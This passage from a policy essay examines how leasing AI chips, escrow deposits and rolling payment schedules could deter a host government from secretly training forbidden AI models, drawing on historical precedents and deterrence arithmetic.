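Under a lease, the ruler never owns the chips. If the payer instead sold him five years' worth at the start, he could cheat, keep those chips, and lose only later deliveries. But a lease does not physically stop him from seizing chips on his own territory.

The payer could keep the chips at home and let the ruler's country use them over the internet. The payer could then end access immediately, but the ruler would not get a data centre or the jobs and contracts that come with it. Belfield describes another option, a chip that would slow down or stop unless it regularly received electronic permission to keep running. Chip designers would still have to finish developing this feature, and Scholefield and colleagues note that chips already in use might need replacing or modifying.

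The host would worry that the payer could use a remote switch for other purposes. Both sides could reduce this risk by giving an independent body a share of control, so that the payer could not switch off the chips alone.

The length of the lease matters as much as its yearly value. Even with 90% detection and a 95% reliable donor, a five-year lease would fail from the start. The five remaining payments would be worth about 968 million dollars to the ruler, so a 90% chance of losing them has an expected cost of 871 million, less than he could gain by cheating. Deterring him takes at least seven remaining payments, so a ten-year lease would stop deterring him after the fourth payment.

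A rolling lease avoids this problem. Each time the host passes its annual inspection, the payer adds another year, so the ruler always has the same number of payments to lose. The payer could instead save a large bonus for the end, but the ruler would have to trust a government that might not take office for another decade.

Paying in instalments has a good precedent, because the Multilateral Fund paid China that way to close its CFC plants, whereas remote switches on chips have no such record. The instalment precedent could help in negotiations, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that states will have more confidence in terms that have worked before.

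### Escrow

In escrow, a neutral party holds money and releases it when both sides have met agreed conditions. The payer could deposit several years of lease payments in advance. If a new government in the paying country then cancelled the deal, the host would keep receiving the deposited money as long as it passed inspections.

For the ruler to treat the donor as 95% reliable, the donor would have to deposit about seven years' payments, or $2.1 billion. The lease can hold with a much smaller deposit. If the chance of detection is 90% and the donor still has only an 80% chance of continuing each year, two years' payments in escrow, or $600 million, are just enough. The donor would have to top up the account every year.

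Escrow cannot make restraint last indefinitely after a donor leaves. Two remaining payments are too small to deter a ruler who could gain $1 billion by breaking the agreement. The deposit only gives him a reason to begin complying and gives the donor's successor time to reconsider.

The United States and Iran used escrow to end the hostage crisis in 1981. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money after the hostages had left Iran. The condition was simple, and everyone could see whether Iran had met it.

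A later attempt went less well for Iran. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil money went to accounts in Qatar to pay for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said that Iran would not get access to the money for now. An escrow account is less reliable when the payer can influence its holder. For an AI agreement, the holder would also need a clear rule for deciding when an inspection had failed, since the evidence might be ambiguous.

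### When the payment makes cheating more attractive

The leased chips could help the host train a forbidden model. If they raise the gain from cheating from 1 billion to 2 billion dollars, the ruler needs 370 million a year to comply. Better inspections would not then be enough to keep him in the agreement, because he would need 333 million a year even if inspectors caught every violation.

At 300 million dollars a year, the deal holds only if the gain from cheating stays below about 1.6 billion. The payer could try to keep the gain below that level by limiting what the chips can do. Training a large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips, while many everyday uses of existing models need far fewer chips. Belfield suggests that states could export chips with limited connections to places where they would not send ordinary ones. If the leased chips added only 400 million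 dollars to the gain from cheating instead of 1 billion, the ruler would need 259 million a year, and the deal would hold. However, developers are trying to spread training across weakly connected chips, and limiting connections would be less useful if they succeeded.

Trade could also make up the difference, without the payer sending the ruler more chips. If a violation would cost his AI company another 100 million dollars a year in sales to certified countries, he would have 400 million a year at stake, more than the 370 million he needs.

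The temptation to cheat may also grow over time. If the gain from cheating started at 1 billion dollars and rose by 20% a year, a lease worth 300 million would stop being enough during the third year. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies this problem for two leading rivals that agree to pause AI development. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so either could catch up with or overtake the other more quickly if it secretly resumed, leaving the other less time to respond.

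In Gan's example, the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. The agreement can last about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These results depend on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months, but they still suggest that an agreement should limit the growth of computing power or require regular renegotiation.

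### Who would pay?

Twenty leases of this size would cost 6 billion dollars a year, less than 3% of what the OECD's aid committee members gave to developing countries in 2024. Rich governments could afford that, but it would far exceed earlier programmes for sharing AI. An American partnership announced in 2024 pledged 100 million dollars. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit agency approved nearly 8 million dollars of financing for foreign buyers of American AI technology.

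Governments could pay through their aid budgets, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Voters may also be reluctant to support a programme that succeeds when a training run doesn't happen. If they see only their government sending valuable chips to a foreign ruler, an opposition candidate could win votes by promising to end the shipments.

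AI companies could contribute some of their profits. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI began with a limit on its investors' returns and planned to give anything above it to a non-profit organisation. By early 2025 it was reportedly preparing to abandon the limit to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues also note that a company's legal duties to shareholders may prevent it from giving profits away. A company that leases the chips should not be responsible for checking how the host uses them, because it could lose a customer by reporting a violation.

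A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and chipmakers and use the dividends to pay for the leases. The fund's income would not depend on a yearly vote, which could make the payments more reliable. But if the shares paid 1% a year in dividends, the fund would have to own 30 billion dollars' worth to pay for a single lease.

For rich hosts such as the United Arab Emirates, the payer could offer export licences instead of leases and spend its money on inspections. Poorer hosts would need the subsidy as well. With escrow in place, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% reduces the payment the ruler in the example needs by 148 million dollars a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much a year on better inspections for each such host.
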